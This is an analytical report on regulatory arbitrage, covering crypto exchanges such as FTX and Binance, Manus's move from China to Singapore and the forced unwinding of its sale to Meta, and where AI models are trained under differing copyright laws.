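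Bankman-Fried was extradited to New York, but prosecutors also had to show that American law covered what he had done. His lawyers argued that the alleged commodities fraud was mostly foreign. They also pointed out that having an American bank account does not oblige a foreign company to register as a money transmitter. Judge Kaplan agreed that an account alone was not enough, but let the charges go to trial because prosecutors alleged much more. They said that American companies and bank accounts had handled customers' deposits and withdrawals, and that some of the transfers had passed through New York. They also alleged that Bankman-Fried had misled Americans in testimony to the Senate and in Super Bowl advertisements.

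The Bahamas kept some control over Bankman-Fried's trial because its 1990 treaty with the United States let prosecutors try him only for the offences for which it had extradited him, unless it agreed to more. The Bahamian warrant left out a charge about illegal campaign donations. The Popehat Report speculates that Bahamian officials may have considered this charge political. Judge Kaplan separated five other charges from the trial because they raised the same treaty question. A jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud and conspiracy in November 2023, and he was sentenced to 25 years in prison. An appeals court upheld the conviction in June 2026, according to Reuters' *Sam Bankman-Fried loses bid to overturn crypto fraud conviction* (2026).

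FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, stole about $8 billion from customers, a crime that has little to do with how much leverage an exchange may offer. The Bahamas may well have given FTX the looser derivatives rules it wanted, but moving there could not protect him from a fraud prosecution by the United States, whose banks and customers he had used.

### Binance and the customers it said it had blocked

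Binance began in Shanghai and later said it had no headquarters. It declined to say where its main exchange was, according to the Los Angeles Times' *CEO of world’s largest crypto exchange pleads guilty* (2023). This made it hard for any country to regulate Binance as a local company. However, the American rule requiring money transmitters to register covers a business "wherever located" if a substantial part of its activity is in the United States. Americans were Binance's largest group of customers.

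In 2019 Binance announced that it would block Americans and opened a separate exchange for them, Binance.US. If it had blocked them, it could have stayed outside much of American financial law. Instead, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Binance and CEO Plead Guilty to Federal Charges in $4B Resolution*, executives including the founder, Changpeng Zhao, planned to help the biggest American traders open new accounts through offshore entities. Employees encouraged these traders to submit information suggesting that they were not in the United States. Binance depended on these traders because their large volumes made it easy for everyone else to trade.

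Binance made more than $1.6 billion in profit from American users between August 2017 and October 2022. Its software also matched American users with users in Iran, in over $898 million of trades that violated American sanctions. In November 2023 the company pleaded guilty, agreed to pay $4.3 billion and accepted an independent monitor for three years. Lisa Monaco, the deputy attorney general, said that companies serving American customers must obey American law.

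Zhao, a Canadian citizen, pleaded guilty in person in Seattle, so the United States didn't need another country to hand him over. His plea was part of a settlement that let Binance keep operating, according to Bloomberg Law's *Binance Pleads Guilty, Loses CZ, Pays Fines to End Legal Woes* (2023). He resigned, agreed to a $50 million fine and later served four months in jail. President Trump pardoned him in 2025. Bankman-Fried has also applied for a pardon, but White writes in *Second Circuit rejects Sam Bankman-Fried’s appeal* that he lacks the industry support Zhao had.

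Binance's financial penalty was about 2.7 times its profit from American users, but it might not have done better by obeying the law from the beginning. Its American traders helped make it the world's largest exchange, and it kept that position after paying the penalty. An investment firm connected to leaders of the United Arab Emirates has since bought a $2 billion stake in the company.

### Who came back after 2025

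Trump promised in the 2024 campaign to make the United States the crypto capital of the world, and in 2025 he appointed regulators who were friendlier to the industry. If strict enforcement drove companies out, some should now be returning. Nobody seems to have measured any return as carefully as the shift after 2017, and the best-known examples are mixed.

Binance finally appeared to choose a headquarters in December 2025. *Binance has been proudly nomadic for years* (Weiss, 2025) reports that the company pointed to Abu Dhabi, where it had obtained three licences. In its announcement, Binance (2025) stressed that the regulator of Abu Dhabi's financial zone had authorised its global platform. The company had once avoided naming any regulator, and it may have publicised this one because large customers and investors wanted reassurance.

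In October 2026, Binance.US was seeking up to $100 million in funding at a valuation of about $1 billion, down from $4.5 billion in 2022, according to The Paypers' *Binance.US seeks USD 100 mln in new funding* (2026). It lost much of its market share after the 2023 settlement and has not won its old customers back, even though federal policy has become friendlier. It is still trying to restore some of its state licences.

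Hyperliquid, a fast-growing trading platform whose main developer is in Singapore, is the clearest candidate to enter the American market. It specialises in perpetual futures, which are bets on prices with no expiry date, and it is not officially open to Americans. The Straits Times' *Trump opens door to Hyperliquid as US pulls crypto trade onshore* reports that in August 2026 Trump said the chairman of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates derivatives, was working to bring it in legally. Shares in an American company that holds Hyperliquid's token rose by as much as 31 per cent, while shares in the exchange operator Cboe fell by up to 6.1 per cent. Investors evidently thought access to American customers was worth a lot, but Hyperliquid could gain that access while its developers stay in Singapore.

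The industry's own statements are little help in judging whether companies are still leaving or have returned. On 29 July 2026, while urging the Senate to pass a crypto bill, the investment firm Digital Currency Group warned that unclear rules were still sending companies to Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, according to International Business Times' *A Major Crypto Firm Is Backing The Clarity Act* (2026). Three weeks later, technology and finance executives who were guests at the White House credited Trump's policies with bringing investment back, as IANS's *Tech leaders rally behind Trump’s crypto push* reports. Several of them ran companies that had always been American, such as Coinbase, Kraken and Gemini, so their optimism is little evidence of whether others have returned.

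### What an AI company could copy

Like these crypto companies, an AI developer could cheaply register a new parent company abroad. If it still had paying customers in the United States, it would face American market-access rules, as Binance did. It would also have more trouble disguising those customers than a crypto company would, because large businesses that buy AI services sign contracts and expect invoices. A developer that releases a model for anyone to download is closer to a token seller, because it can reach Americans without managing their accounts.

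Training a frontier model is much harder to relocate than a token sale, because it takes data centres, electricity and specialist staff. If the SEC's warning moved only a modest share of token sales, which need little more than a website, a similar warning about AI would probably move a much smaller share of AI training. An outright ban could have a larger effect, because developers would have to move or stop.

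Extradition would also be less useful against an AI company than it was against Bankman-Fried. Extradition treaties generally cover only serious conduct that both countries treat as a crime, such as fraud. A founder who moved a laboratory abroad to avoid a law on testing or licensing would often have committed no crime in the new country. The United States would then have to rely mainly on the company's need for American customers, money and suppliers.

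## Manus: an AI company that moved from China to Singapore

In 2025 Manus moved its head office and core engineers to Singapore, unlike a crypto company that registers abroad but leaves its programmers at home. This is the clearest completed relocation of an AI company so far. But Manus left China, not California, and moved largely to get closer to American investors and customers. Within six months it had sold itself to Meta, the American owner of Facebook. In April 2026 the Chinese government ordered the parties to undo the sale, and they did.

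### From Beijing to Singapore to Meta

Manus is an AI agent for tasks such as market research and coding. Its parent company, Butterfly Effect, began in Beijing in April 2022, and engineers there built the early version. Chambers' *Offshore Shell, Onshore Roots*, an analysis by a Chinese disputes lawyer, notes that a Singapore company of the same name existed by about 2023. Manus was therefore registered abroad well before its staff moved.

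The agent's launch in March 2025 made the company famous. That spring the American venture capital firm Benchmark led a $75 million investment, reportedly at a valuation of $500 million. In July Manus closed its Chinese offices, which had about 120 employees. Seasia's *Manus moves HQ to Singapore, cuts jobs in China* reports that more than 40 core technical staff moved to Singapore and that the company laid off some of the others. Manus also stopped serving Chinese users. By December it had 105 employees in Singapore, Tokyo and San Francisco, and its annual recurring revenue had passed $100 million.

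On 29 December Manus announced that it was joining Meta. The companies never disclosed the price, but Business Standard's *China orders Meta to unwind $2 billion acquisition of AI startup Manus* puts it at more than $2 billion. That is about $19 million per employee and at least four times Manus's valuation eight months earlier.

### Which rules Manus was escaping

Since January 2025, American rules have barred US investors from funding some Chinese companies that work on AI, advanced semiconductors or quantum computing, and have required them to notify the Treasury about investments in others. The Treasury was reviewing Benchmark's investment in Manus when the company moved. Investors had reportedly asked Manus to move its headquarters, according to GMT8 Press' *Manus Exits China Market Amid $500 Million Valuation*.

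An American fund that wants to invest in a company whose engineers build AI agents in Beijing may have to notify the Treasury, and may have to drop the deal. If the same engineers work for a company with its headquarters in Singapore and no business in China, the fund can argue that the company is no longer Chinese and the rules don't apply. *The Manus Decision* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Morgan Lewis, says American funds now often make this kind of restructuring a condition of investing. Their contracts may require a start-up to move key staff out of China, close its operations there and block Chinese users, all of which Manus did.

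Manus also had other American restrictions to consider. T. K. Lin's *Has China become too risky a home for AI startups?* describes access to high-end chips as a major factor, because Washington had tightened its export controls that April and then partly relaxed them in July. Chips were probably less urgent for Manus than for a company that trains large models, since Manus built its agent on other developers' models, including Claude, which Anthropic does not offer in China. A Singapore headquarters made it easier to keep using such models and to sell to Western customers who were wary of a Chinese supplier. Juro Osawa's *Startup Behind Manus AI Agent Navigates U.S.-China Tensions After Benchmark Deal* reports that the company's leaders had discussed a foreign headquarters soon after the Benchmark deal.

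The move got around Chinese rules that limit how AI companies can send intellectual property and capital abroad. Business Standard's sources say Manus left without asking Chinese regulators for approval. Meta maintained that its acquisition of Manus fully complied with the law.

Binance and Minicircle wanted to avoid rules about how they ran their businesses. The American investment rules instead restricted who could finance a Chinese company, and did not limit how Manus built or sold its agent. Manus could therefore escape them only by ceasing to be a Chinese company, and whether it had done so depended partly on the Chinese government.

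### The one-sentence order

China's commerce ministry said on 8 January 2026 that it would assess whether the sale complied with Chinese law. On 27 April the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the country's main economic planning agency, published a one-sentence decision. Its office for security reviews of foreign investment prohibited the investment and required the parties to withdraw from the deal. The notice gave no reasons and did not name Meta. According to O'Melveny's *China Unwinds Meta's Acquisition of Manus* (2026), China had never used this review system to undo a completed deal before.

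The legal basis was a set of measures that took effect in 2021. They cover foreign investment made "directly or indirectly" within China, including the purchase of a domestic company's shares or assets. Investors must report a deal in advance if it gives them control of a company in a sensitive field, such as important information technology. The office can prohibit a deal that it finds affects national security, and if the prohibited deal has already gone through, the parties must undo it.

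Chambers reconstructs how the NDRC could have claimed authority over the deal even though Meta bought a Singapore company. Chinese engineers developed the product in Beijing, and a Chinese company then transferred the business to a foreign one with much the same team and technology. If the regulator treats that transfer and the later sale as a single transaction, Meta indirectly acquired a Chinese business. On this reading, a founder who moves a Beijing start-up to Singapore before selling it to an American buyer is in the same position as one who sells it directly.

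This reasoning is plausible, but it stretches the words "within China". It is also unclear what Manus still had there. Morgan Lewis says the original Chinese company had been dissolved, but Lin cited a report in July 2025 that Butterfly Effect was still based in China. If nothing remained, the regulator was relying only on the company's past, and the measures set no limit on how far back it may look. A start-up that left ten years ago and has since rewritten all its code would not know whether it was free to sell.

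Chambers and O'Melveny both take the notice's reference to the Manus "project" as a sign that the NDRC was looking beyond the Singapore company to the underlying business. They may be reading too much into one word, because the state news agency's English version, Xinhua's *China announces decision ordering revocation of Manus acquisition deal* (2026), refers to "the Manus acquisition project", where "project" means the deal itself.

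Beijing could have used other laws, but they fitted the case badly. China's export controls apply to listed technologies, and Morgan Lewis found no specific entry for large language models or AI agents. The July 2025 revision of MOFCOM and MOST's *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export* (2025) had added battery manufacturing technologies. Neither export controls nor data-transfer rules would have let the government reverse a change of ownership. A competition review would have been slow and would have required evidence of harm to competition and published reasons. The security review required none of this, and the parties could not appeal the result.

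The United States has also asserted authority over a company registered abroad. In 2020 it ordered ByteDance, the Chinese-founded owner of TikTok, to divest TikTok's American business, even though ByteDance's parent company is in the Cayman Islands. But TikTok had about 170 million American users, so its connection to the United States was current and obvious. TikTok was also able to argue its case up to the Supreme Court, which ruled against it in January 2025 and published its reasons. Manus had no such chance, although according to Chambers, Chinese officials probably negotiated with the parties before issuing the order.

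### How China enforced the order abroad

At first it was doubtful that China could make Meta comply. By April, Manus staff were working in Meta's Singapore offices, Manus's code was in Meta's services, and Manus's investors had been paid. The Straits Times' *Beijing sends warning on 'de-Chinaing'* quoted Laila Khawaja, a research director at Gavekal Technologies, who called the decision "largely symbolic" because the money and technology had already changed hands. China had banned Facebook and Instagram years before, so it couldn't threaten to block them.

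The Chinese government still had power over the founders. In March regulators summoned the chief executive, Xiao Hong, and the chief scientist, Ji Yichao, to Beijing. Business Standard, citing five sources, reports that the authorities then barred both from leaving China. The Wall Street Journal described the restriction as guidance, not a formal ban, according to Chambers, and the commerce ministry said on 2 April that it was unaware of the matter. Whether the restriction was formal probably made little difference to the founders. They had returned to China when summoned, so the government did not need another country to hand them over, as American prosecutors had needed the Bahamas to do with Sam Bankman-Fried.

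Meta also had some reason to cooperate, because Chinese companies that sell to foreign consumers buy a lot of advertising on its platforms, even though people in China cannot legally use them. Morgan Lewis argues that orders like this are easier to enforce when the parties have stronger remaining ties to China. A founder with no family in China and a buyer with no Chinese revenue could more easily ignore one.

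From the beginning of June, Meta barred Manus staff from its internal data systems, according to The Business Times' *Meta starts unwinding Singapore-based Manus deal by splitting operations, data* (2026). On 11 August, Manus told users that it would become independent again and delete some of the data they had generated since the sale. Caixin's *Manus Cuts Ties With Meta as Tencent Emerges as Top Backer* (2026) reported that former investors had bought the company back for $2 billion. The buyers included the Chinese technology company Tencent and the investment firms ZhenFund and HSG. Benchmark, the largest shareholder before the sale, did not take part, and its former stake went to Tencent. Manus formally resumed independent operations on 1 September.

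The order was therefore more than symbolic, since Meta lost the company and a Chinese investor replaced an American one. But Khawaja had a point about the technology, because Meta's engineers had months to study the code and a buyback cannot remove what they learned. Manus also differs from what it was before the sale. According to Global Times' *Manus builds China team, pushes for domestic comeback after Meta acquisition unwound*, it is hiring to develop products for the Chinese market and working with Chinese model developers, while continuing to serve users abroad.

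Manus may now have more trouble with the American rules it moved to avoid. Before the order, an investor could reasonably argue that Manus was no longer a Chinese company. Morgan Lewis points out that when Beijing successfully claims authority over such a company, American regulators have a reason to treat it as Chinese. A large Chinese shareholder gives them another reason.

### Singapore-washing and MiroMind

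Investors and journalists call it "Singapore-washing" when a Chinese company moves to Singapore so that foreigners will stop treating it as Chinese. The term is unfair to Manus because it suggests a change in label only, whereas Manus shut its Chinese offices, gave up its Chinese users and moved much of its technical team. If these steps were not enough, registering in Singapore and renting an office there will do little to protect other companies.

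In a Reuters report by Fanny Potkin, Kok and Fu, Singapore venture capitalist Tan Yinglan says that a Chinese founder who sets up in Singapore must no longer hold a Chinese passport or employ engineers in China. Tan says the company's revenue, data and headquarters must also be outside China. A founder would have to emigrate to meet these conditions, probably before the company is worth much.

MiroMind, a second AI start-up with Chinese roots, chose to split itself up. Its founder, Chen Tianqiao, made a fortune in Chinese online games and now lives in California. He has put $100 million into the company, which employs more than 60 scientists in places including Singapore, Tokyo and Seattle. In March 2026, while Beijing was still investigating Manus, Chinese officials warned Chen's team not to transfer technology out of China unilaterally. The Washington Post reported that they also told MiroMind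 not to send talent abroad.

Chen settled the matter by promising internal firewalls. The Straits Times' *Chinese billionaire overhauls AI start-up* describes rules that bar staff from sharing information or code between the Chinese and overseas businesses, and that minimise transfers of people, data and assets. Chen said this could feel like "cutting off our own limbs". The arrangement lets MiroMind seek foreign money for its overseas business without closing the Chinese one. But a research company gains a good deal when its scientists work on the same code, and two separate teams may have to solve some problems twice.

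MiroMind had also fallen out with one of its leading scientists, Dai Jifeng, a professor at Tsinghua University in Beijing. Dai told the Washington Post that he left because the company had tried to force him to move overseas, which Chen denies. Whoever is right, the dispute shows a practical limit on relocation, since researchers with posts in China may not want to leave even if a start-up can transfer its patents quickly.

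### China tightens its exit controls

An exit control is a government measure that stops people, technology, money or a company from leaving the country. China improvised several against Manus and has since written broader ones into law. Its Regulation on Outbound Investment took effect on 1 July 2026. According to the translation in Geopolitechs' *The End of "Business Only" Overseas Expansion*, Article 13 prohibits investors from sending technical staff abroad to transfer technology that China has banned from export, and requires them to get permission first for technology on the restricted list. Article 15 creates a security review for investments abroad and for later sales of the assets.

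The regulation also covers individuals who live in China, so a founder who personally sets up a company in Singapore now counts as an "investor". Morrison Foerster's *China’s ODI Rules Just Changed* (2026), another law firm's briefing, says that regulators can look at a series of steps as one arrangement, such as when a company moves its engineers one year and raises foreign money the next. Chambers attributes much the same reasoning to the NDRC in the Manus case, but now there is a written rule behind it.

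Penalties include fines of 0.1 to 1 per cent of the investment, or $2 million to $20 million on a $2 billion deal. A successful founder might accept such a fine as a cost of leaving. The main deterrent is that regulators can also confiscate illegal gains, force the investor to dispose of shares and ban further investment abroad for up to three years.

Article 13 might not have stopped Manus, because it applies only to technology that China prohibits or restricts, and the export catalogue had no specific entry for AI agents. The security review in Article 15 is much broader, but the government has not yet specified how it will work. Officials had put the regulation on their legislative agenda for 2025, and drafting took more than a year, so it was not wholly a response to Manus.

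More detailed NDRC rules took effect on 1 December. Akshita Singh, in *China tightens outbound investment rules to curb technology outflows*, reports that Chinese investors must now notify the authorities at least ten working days before reinvesting any amount through a foreign company they control. The old threshold was $300 million. Singh also reports travel restrictions on technology professionals whose departure could threaten national security. Bloomberg reported that officials had told leading AI start-ups, including Moonshot AI and StepFun, to reject American capital. Li Chao, an NDRC spokesman, denied this, saying "We have never required Chinese tech firms not to accept foreign investment", according to Iris Deng, in *Despite blocking Meta’s Manus deal, China says ‘door open’*.

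Chambers defends the Manus order as protection for a domestic industry. Start-ups in China benefit from plentiful data and cheap engineers and electricity, and the country loses if each promising one then sells itself to a large American company. Morgan Lewis adds that public money pays for some of the research and training. This is a reasonable complaint, but it justifies making a departing company repay some of the benefit as much as it justifies making the company stay. Strict controls could also backfire. A founder who knows that Beijing may claim anything developed in China has a good reason to leave before starting development, and China would then lose both the company and the kind of work that Manus did there for years.

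### American companies that open offices in Singapore

OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic have also been expanding in Singapore, but none of them has left the United States. OpenAI opened a regional office there in 2024. In May 2026 it committed S$300 million ($234 million) to developing AI in Singapore and announced its first applied AI laboratory outside the United States. Angelica Ang (2026) explains in *Both U.S. and Chinese AI firms are setting up shop in Singapore* that the laboratory will be a base for engineers who work inside customers' organisations and adapt OpenAI's products to their needs.

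This is a sales and engineering operation that is small by the standards of frontier AI. The S$300 million is less than 0.25 per cent of the $100 billion that OpenAI thought a single five-gigawatt data centre might cost. Anthropic was advertising local jobs in finance, product support and economic research. Many multinational companies run their Asian business from Singapore, so a developer that sells to large firms has an obvious reason to put staff near them. Notion, an American company that makes office software, said its first priority there was meeting customers.

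Some companies go to Singapore for engineers. Plaud, a San Francisco maker of AI note-taking devices, had no employees there until 2025 and had 100 by June 2026. Its chief executive, Nathan Xu, said that hiring the best engineers was the company's biggest problem and praised the local universities. Visas are another reason. The Trump administration has made the H-1B visa for skilled workers harder to plan around. An adviser whose firm has helped about 50 Chinese AI-related companies set up in Singapore since 2024 told Potkin and colleagues that the country sometimes approves an employment pass within three days.

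A company that hires an Indian engineer in Singapore because it can't get them an American visa is practicing mild regulatory arbitrage, but it is avoiding limits on whom it may employ rather than on what its AI may do.

### How light Singapore's AI rules are

Singapore has no general AI law like the EU's, and developers do not need a licence to train or release a general-purpose model. The government publishes a voluntary Model AI Governance Framework, first issued in 2019 and later extended to generative AI and agents, which recommends measures such as testing, human oversight and clear responsibility when something goes wrong. The government also offers voluntary testing software called AI Verify.

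Other laws still apply to AI companies. The Personal Data Protection Act generally requires a company to have consent or a recognised exception before it uses personal data, and a large company can be fined up to 10 per cent of its turnover in Singapore for breaking the law. Software that diagnoses patients must meet medical device rules. In 2024 Parliament banned realistic fake videos of candidates during elections. A company selling an AI agent that plans holidays could therefore launch it without asking for approval, but would have to protect customers' data.

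This is a real loosening of the rules for a company leaving China, where providers of many public generative AI services must pass a security assessment and register their algorithms before launch. An American company gains much less, because it can already release a model at home without a federal licence. The executives who told Ang why they chose Singapore cited customers, engineers and a welcoming government, and none mentioned lighter AI rules. They might not disclose such a motive, but their hiring fits the reasons they gave.

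Prime Minister Lawrence Wong markets Singapore as stable and predictable, which is different from being permissive. Singapore can't fully guarantee that stability, because it depends on how Beijing and Washington treat companies there. The Manus order made Singapore less appealing to Chinese founders. In June 2026 the US government barred non-Americans from using Anthropic's Mythos model, which raised the possibility that companies in Singapore would lose access to the best American systems. Singapore has more control over its copyright law, which has an exception that lets developers copy works for computational analysis.

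## Training AI models where copyright law allows it

Singapore's exception is useful to AI developers because training a model involves copying, and a country's copyright law generally covers only copies made there. A company can therefore do the copying on servers in a more permissive country without moving anything else. *Permission to learn*, a paper from the British think tank Onward, reports that Stability AI, a London company that makes image generators, says it trains its models entirely outside the UK. It is easy to show that developers train outside countries with strict copyright law, but much harder to show that copyright is the reason.

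### Where the copying happens

To train a model, a developer downloads an enormous collection of text or images, converts it into a form the software can process, and uses it to adjust the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output. The developer copies protected works in at least the first two steps. International treaties require most countries to protect foreign authors but let each country create its own exceptions, so if a developer copies a British novel onto a server in Virginia, the novelist has to rely on American law.

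British copyright law can still apply after a model has been trained abroad, as the UK government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains. A firm in Leeds that trains an American model further on medical textbooks copies those books onto its own servers, and will usually need a licence. If a chatbot reproduces a large part of a novel for a reader in London, the provider may be liable in the UK even though the developer trained the model abroad.

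Companies can train a model in one country and keep its engineers in another, because designing a model doesn't involve copying copyrighted works. The UK government's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* impact assessment (2026) reports no known frontier training in UK data centres, but says that people in the UK help develop frontier models. It values this work at about £2 billion a year.

### How the rules differ

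Many of the relevant exceptions are for "text and data mining", the automated analysis of large amounts of material. A hypothetical developer wants to copy 10 million publicly available, copyrighted web pages to train a commercial model. The owners of 2 million of these pages turn away AI companies with robots.txt, a standard file that lists which pages automated programs should not visit.

| Place | Main rule in late 2026 | Pages the developer could copy without a licence |
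|---|---|---|
| Singapore | Allows copying for computational analysis, including commercial analysis, with lawful access | Probably 10 million |
| Japan | Allows copying that isn't meant to let anyone enjoy the work, unless it unreasonably harms the owner | 8 million, according to official guidance |
| EU | Allows commercial data mining with lawful access, unless the owner opts out | 8 million |
| United States | Allows "fair use", which courts judge case by case | Up to 10 million, at the risk of lawsuits |
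| UK | Allows data mining only for non-commercial research | None |

Singapore has the most generous copyright exception. A developer there may even use pirated copies if it didn't know they were pirated, but it may use the copies it makes only for data analysis. Official guidance narrows Japan's exception, which otherwise looks almost as broad. The guidance excludes datasets sold specifically for analysis, material that owners restrict by technical means, and copying to generate material similar to the original works.

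In the EU, copyright owners who publish online and don't want their work used to train AI must opt out in a form that machines can read. Courts and companies are still working out which forms count, so a developer could honour every robots.txt file and still miss a valid opt-out. A separate exception covers scientific research.

American law is the hardest to summarise because courts decide case by case whether a use is fair. They consider its purpose, the nature of the original work, how much the defendant copied and the effect on the market for the original. Copyright owners have reportedly brought more than 70 cases against AI companies, and the first rulings differ. In 2025 one federal judge held that Anthropic could train a language model on books it had acquired lawfully, but not build a permanent library from pirated ones. Another judge ruled for Meta but warned that large numbers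 of AI-generated works could harm authors enough to defeat a fair use defence in a better-argued case.

In the first appeal ruling, on 29 September 2026, the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that the start-up ROSS had infringed copyright by training a legal search tool on summaries written for Westlaw, a rival product. The court distinguished the tool from generative AI because the tool only retrieved existing passages. But according to The Legal 500's *AI Training And Fair Use After The First Appellate Ruling* (2026), the judges also counted harm to a potential market for licensing works as training data. That could matter for the generative AI cases, because each licensing deal between a developer and a publisher is evidence that such a market exists.

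### Getty Images against Stability AI

Getty Images, an American picture agency, sued Stability AI in the English High Court. Getty said Stability had copied its photographs to train Stable Diffusion, a model that produces images from written descriptions. The UK's copyright exception for non-commercial research might not have protected a company that did this on British servers.

Getty dropped this claim at the end of the trial because it had no evidence that the training took place in the UK. Wiggin (2025), a law firm, reports that Getty also dropped a claim about the images the model produced, because Stability had blocked the prompts Getty used as examples. At a hearing in December 2025, High Court judge Joanna Smith dismissed both claims and ordered that the record show Getty had abandoned them, so that nobody could say the court had ruled on them (*Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability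 AI Ltd*, 2025). The case therefore did not decide whether commercial training in the UK infringes copyright.

Getty could still challenge the import of the finished model into the UK. British law prohibits importing or dealing in an "article" that one has reason to believe is an infringing copy. An article made abroad can count as an infringing copy if making it in the UK would have infringed copyright. Getty argued that the model's weights were such an article, as Travers Smith's *A limited win for the AI industry* explains.

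On 4 November 2025 the judge agreed that an article could be something intangible, such as a trained model. But she held that an infringing copy must contain, or have contained, a copy of the work, and that the weights of Stable Diffusion never contained one. Adde (2026), in *Getty Images v Stability AI*, stresses that this finding rested on the evidence about that particular model.

Suppose a company abroad scans 1,000 British novels without permission, counts how often each word appears, and sends only the table of results to London. Under Getty's argument, the table could be an infringing copy because the company copied the novels to make it, but under the judge's reading it is not, because it contains none of them. Her reading fits the ordinary meaning of "copy" better, but it lets a developer avoid British copyright by doing the copying on a foreign server.

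At the December hearing she gave Getty permission to appeal because the question was new and important. Getty was due to argue its case before the Court of Appeal in November 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*. Another law firm, Lewis Silkin, does not expect a decision until 2027 (*The Manchester Creative Industries AI Summit*, 2026).

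If Getty wins, a developer could be liable in Britain for importing a model that it lawfully trained on unlicensed works in Singapore. British copyright law would then work much like a market-access rule. A company that kept its model on American servers and let British customers use it online might still avoid liability by arguing that it had imported nothing.

If Getty loses, copyright owners may still succeed against a model that has memorised their works. In a case brought by GEMA, a German music rights organisation, a Munich court held that OpenAI's model had memorised song lyrics, because it could output them. Getty won a narrower trade mark claim about watermarks in generated images. The judge based that finding on activity in the UK, so training abroad did not protect Stability from it.

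### What OpenAI asked of the British government

While Getty's case awaited trial, the government consulted on changing the law. It preferred an exception like the EU's, which would let companies mine works unless the owners opted out. OpenAI wanted a broad exception without an opt-out. Its *UK AI and Copyright Consultation Summary* (2025) suggested conditions for that exception, including that developers obtain copies lawfully and take reasonable steps to stop models from producing infringing material.

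OpenAI wrote that companies decide where to train "based on regulatory clarity, infrastructure cost, and ease of compliance". Copyright affects regulatory clarity and ease of compliance, but OpenAI also told the government that energy prices and planning rules for data centres had to be competitive. It said it had been able to invest in the United States because American law has exceptions, including fair use, that protect AI development. It gave the example of Stargate, a plan to spend $500 billion on AI infrastructure there.

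Fair use probably did make that investment safer than British law would have. But if clarity were as important as OpenAI suggested, Singapore and Japan should have been more attractive than the United States, where OpenAI was already defending lawsuits over its training. The US had other advantages for such a large project.

OpenAI also warned that it would struggle to expand its research in the UK if regulation made the country less competitive. Yet in 2023, when British copyright law was already stricter than American law, it chose the UK for its first international office, partly because of the local researchers and engineers. That choice shows that a company can have an office in one country and train its models in another. The warning may still be right in the long run if researchers prefer to work near the computers that train their models.

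The consultation went badly for the developers. Of about 10,100 people and organisations who responded online, 88 per cent wanted licences in all cases and 3 per cent backed the government's preferred exception, according to News Anyway's *Cambridge report finds UK creatives want AI firms forced to disclose training* (2026). Many used template answers from interest groups, so these figures are better evidence of how well the creative industries organised than of public opinion.

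On 18 March 2026 the government announced that it no longer preferred the exception with an opt-out. It proposed to gather more evidence and said it would not change the law until it was confident that reform would work for both the creative industries and AI. Companies that copy protected works in the UK for commercial training still generally need a licence.

Lawyers disagree about what the announcement ruled out. Simmons & Simmons' *A masterclass in can-kicking* (2026) treats the broad exception that OpenAI wanted as ruled out, while Osborne Clarke (2026) says every option remains open. Osborne Clarke's reading seems closer to what the government wrote, because the government declined to choose among the options and promised to look at others. Technology companies are still lobbying for an exception.

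Andy Burnham replaced Keir Starmer as prime minister in July and had not set out a policy on AI and copyright by late October. That month the House of Commons Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee had to ask which minister was in charge, in *AI and copyright* (2026). Writers and artists have not got what they wanted either, since the government has so far proposed best practice on disclosing training data instead of a legal duty.

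### Making opt-outs follow the model into Europe

The EU has tried to stop developers from training elsewhere to escape its opt-outs. Article 53 of the AI Act requires anyone who puts a general-purpose model on the EU market to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including opt-outs. Recital 106, one of the explanatory paragraphs before the Act's articles, adds that providers should meet this duty wherever the training took place, so that no company gains an advantage in Europe by applying lower copyright standards abroad.

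In Singapore, the hypothetical developer could copy all 10 million web pages. But if it planned to sell the model in the EU, under recital 106 it should leave out the 2 million pages whose owners had opted out.

A recital isn't binding by itself. EU courts use recitals to interpret unclear articles, but a recital can't create a duty that the articles don't contain. Lawyers therefore disagree about whether Article 53 already covers training abroad.

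On the narrow view, the article only requires a company to comply with EU copyright law, which does not regulate copying in Singapore. A developer that did all its copying there would not break EU copyright law, so it would not need a policy against such copying. Recital 106 would then be an attempt to extend EU copyright law beyond the EU's territory, which the legislators could have done only in an article.

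On the broad view, the duty comes from the AI Act and is an ordinary market-access rule, with copyright law supplying only the standard. On the narrow view, the duty would have little effect, because large developers usually train in the United States. The broad view seems somewhat stronger, since Article 53 specifically mentions identifying and complying with opt-outs. But a company facing a fine would have a serious argument against the broad view, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the matter for good.

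Even on the broad view, copyright owners would gain less than from a full extension of copyright, because the Act requires developers to have a copyright policy and leaves enforcement to regulators. A photographer in Paris could complain that a developer had ignored an opt-out, but the recital gives photographers no right to sue for copying in Singapore. The dispute matters less for companies that sign the copyright chapter of the EU's voluntary code of practice, because they commit to using web crawlers that follow robots.txt.

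The rule could affect models sold outside Europe. Training a second frontier model just for EU customers is expensive, so a developer that respected the opt-outs would probably leave those 2 million pages out of the training data for the model it sold everywhere.

The UK considered a stricter rule of the same kind. Under one option in its consultation, developers would have needed licences for any model offered in the UK, as if they had trained it there. In the example, that would mean getting permission for all 10 million pages. The government worried that some companies would delay their models or withdraw them from the UK, though it noted that leading developers had not withdrawn from the EU over its transparency requirements. OpenAI objected that applying UK law to lawful activity in other countries would infringe those countries' sovereignty.

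### An Indian court looks at where the material came from

An Indian court has gone further than the EU by applying copyright law itself to training abroad. ANI, an Indian news agency, sued OpenAI for using its articles. In July 2026 the Delhi High Court ruled provisionally that Indian law applied because ANI's material was accessed in India, even though OpenAI's training servers were elsewhere.

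In the same order, the court took the preliminary view that OpenAI had not broken Indian copyright law, because its training fell under the fair dealing exception. OpenAI still appealed on 21 November, arguing that it trains entirely outside India and that merely accessing content does not infringe copyright. Mint's *OpenAI Challenges Delhi High Court Ruling On India’s Copyright Law* (2026) reported that the hearing was due on 5 December.

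OpenAI has good reason to fight the ruling, even though the immediate result was partly in its favour. If courts in other countries looked at where a developer obtained its material, training in Singapore would no longer be enough to avoid stricter laws. A company that collected pages from 50 countries might have to consider the rules of each one. This would protect authors from companies that choose a server location for its lax law, but small developers would find it very difficult to know whether their training was legal.

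### Did copyright decide where anyone trained?

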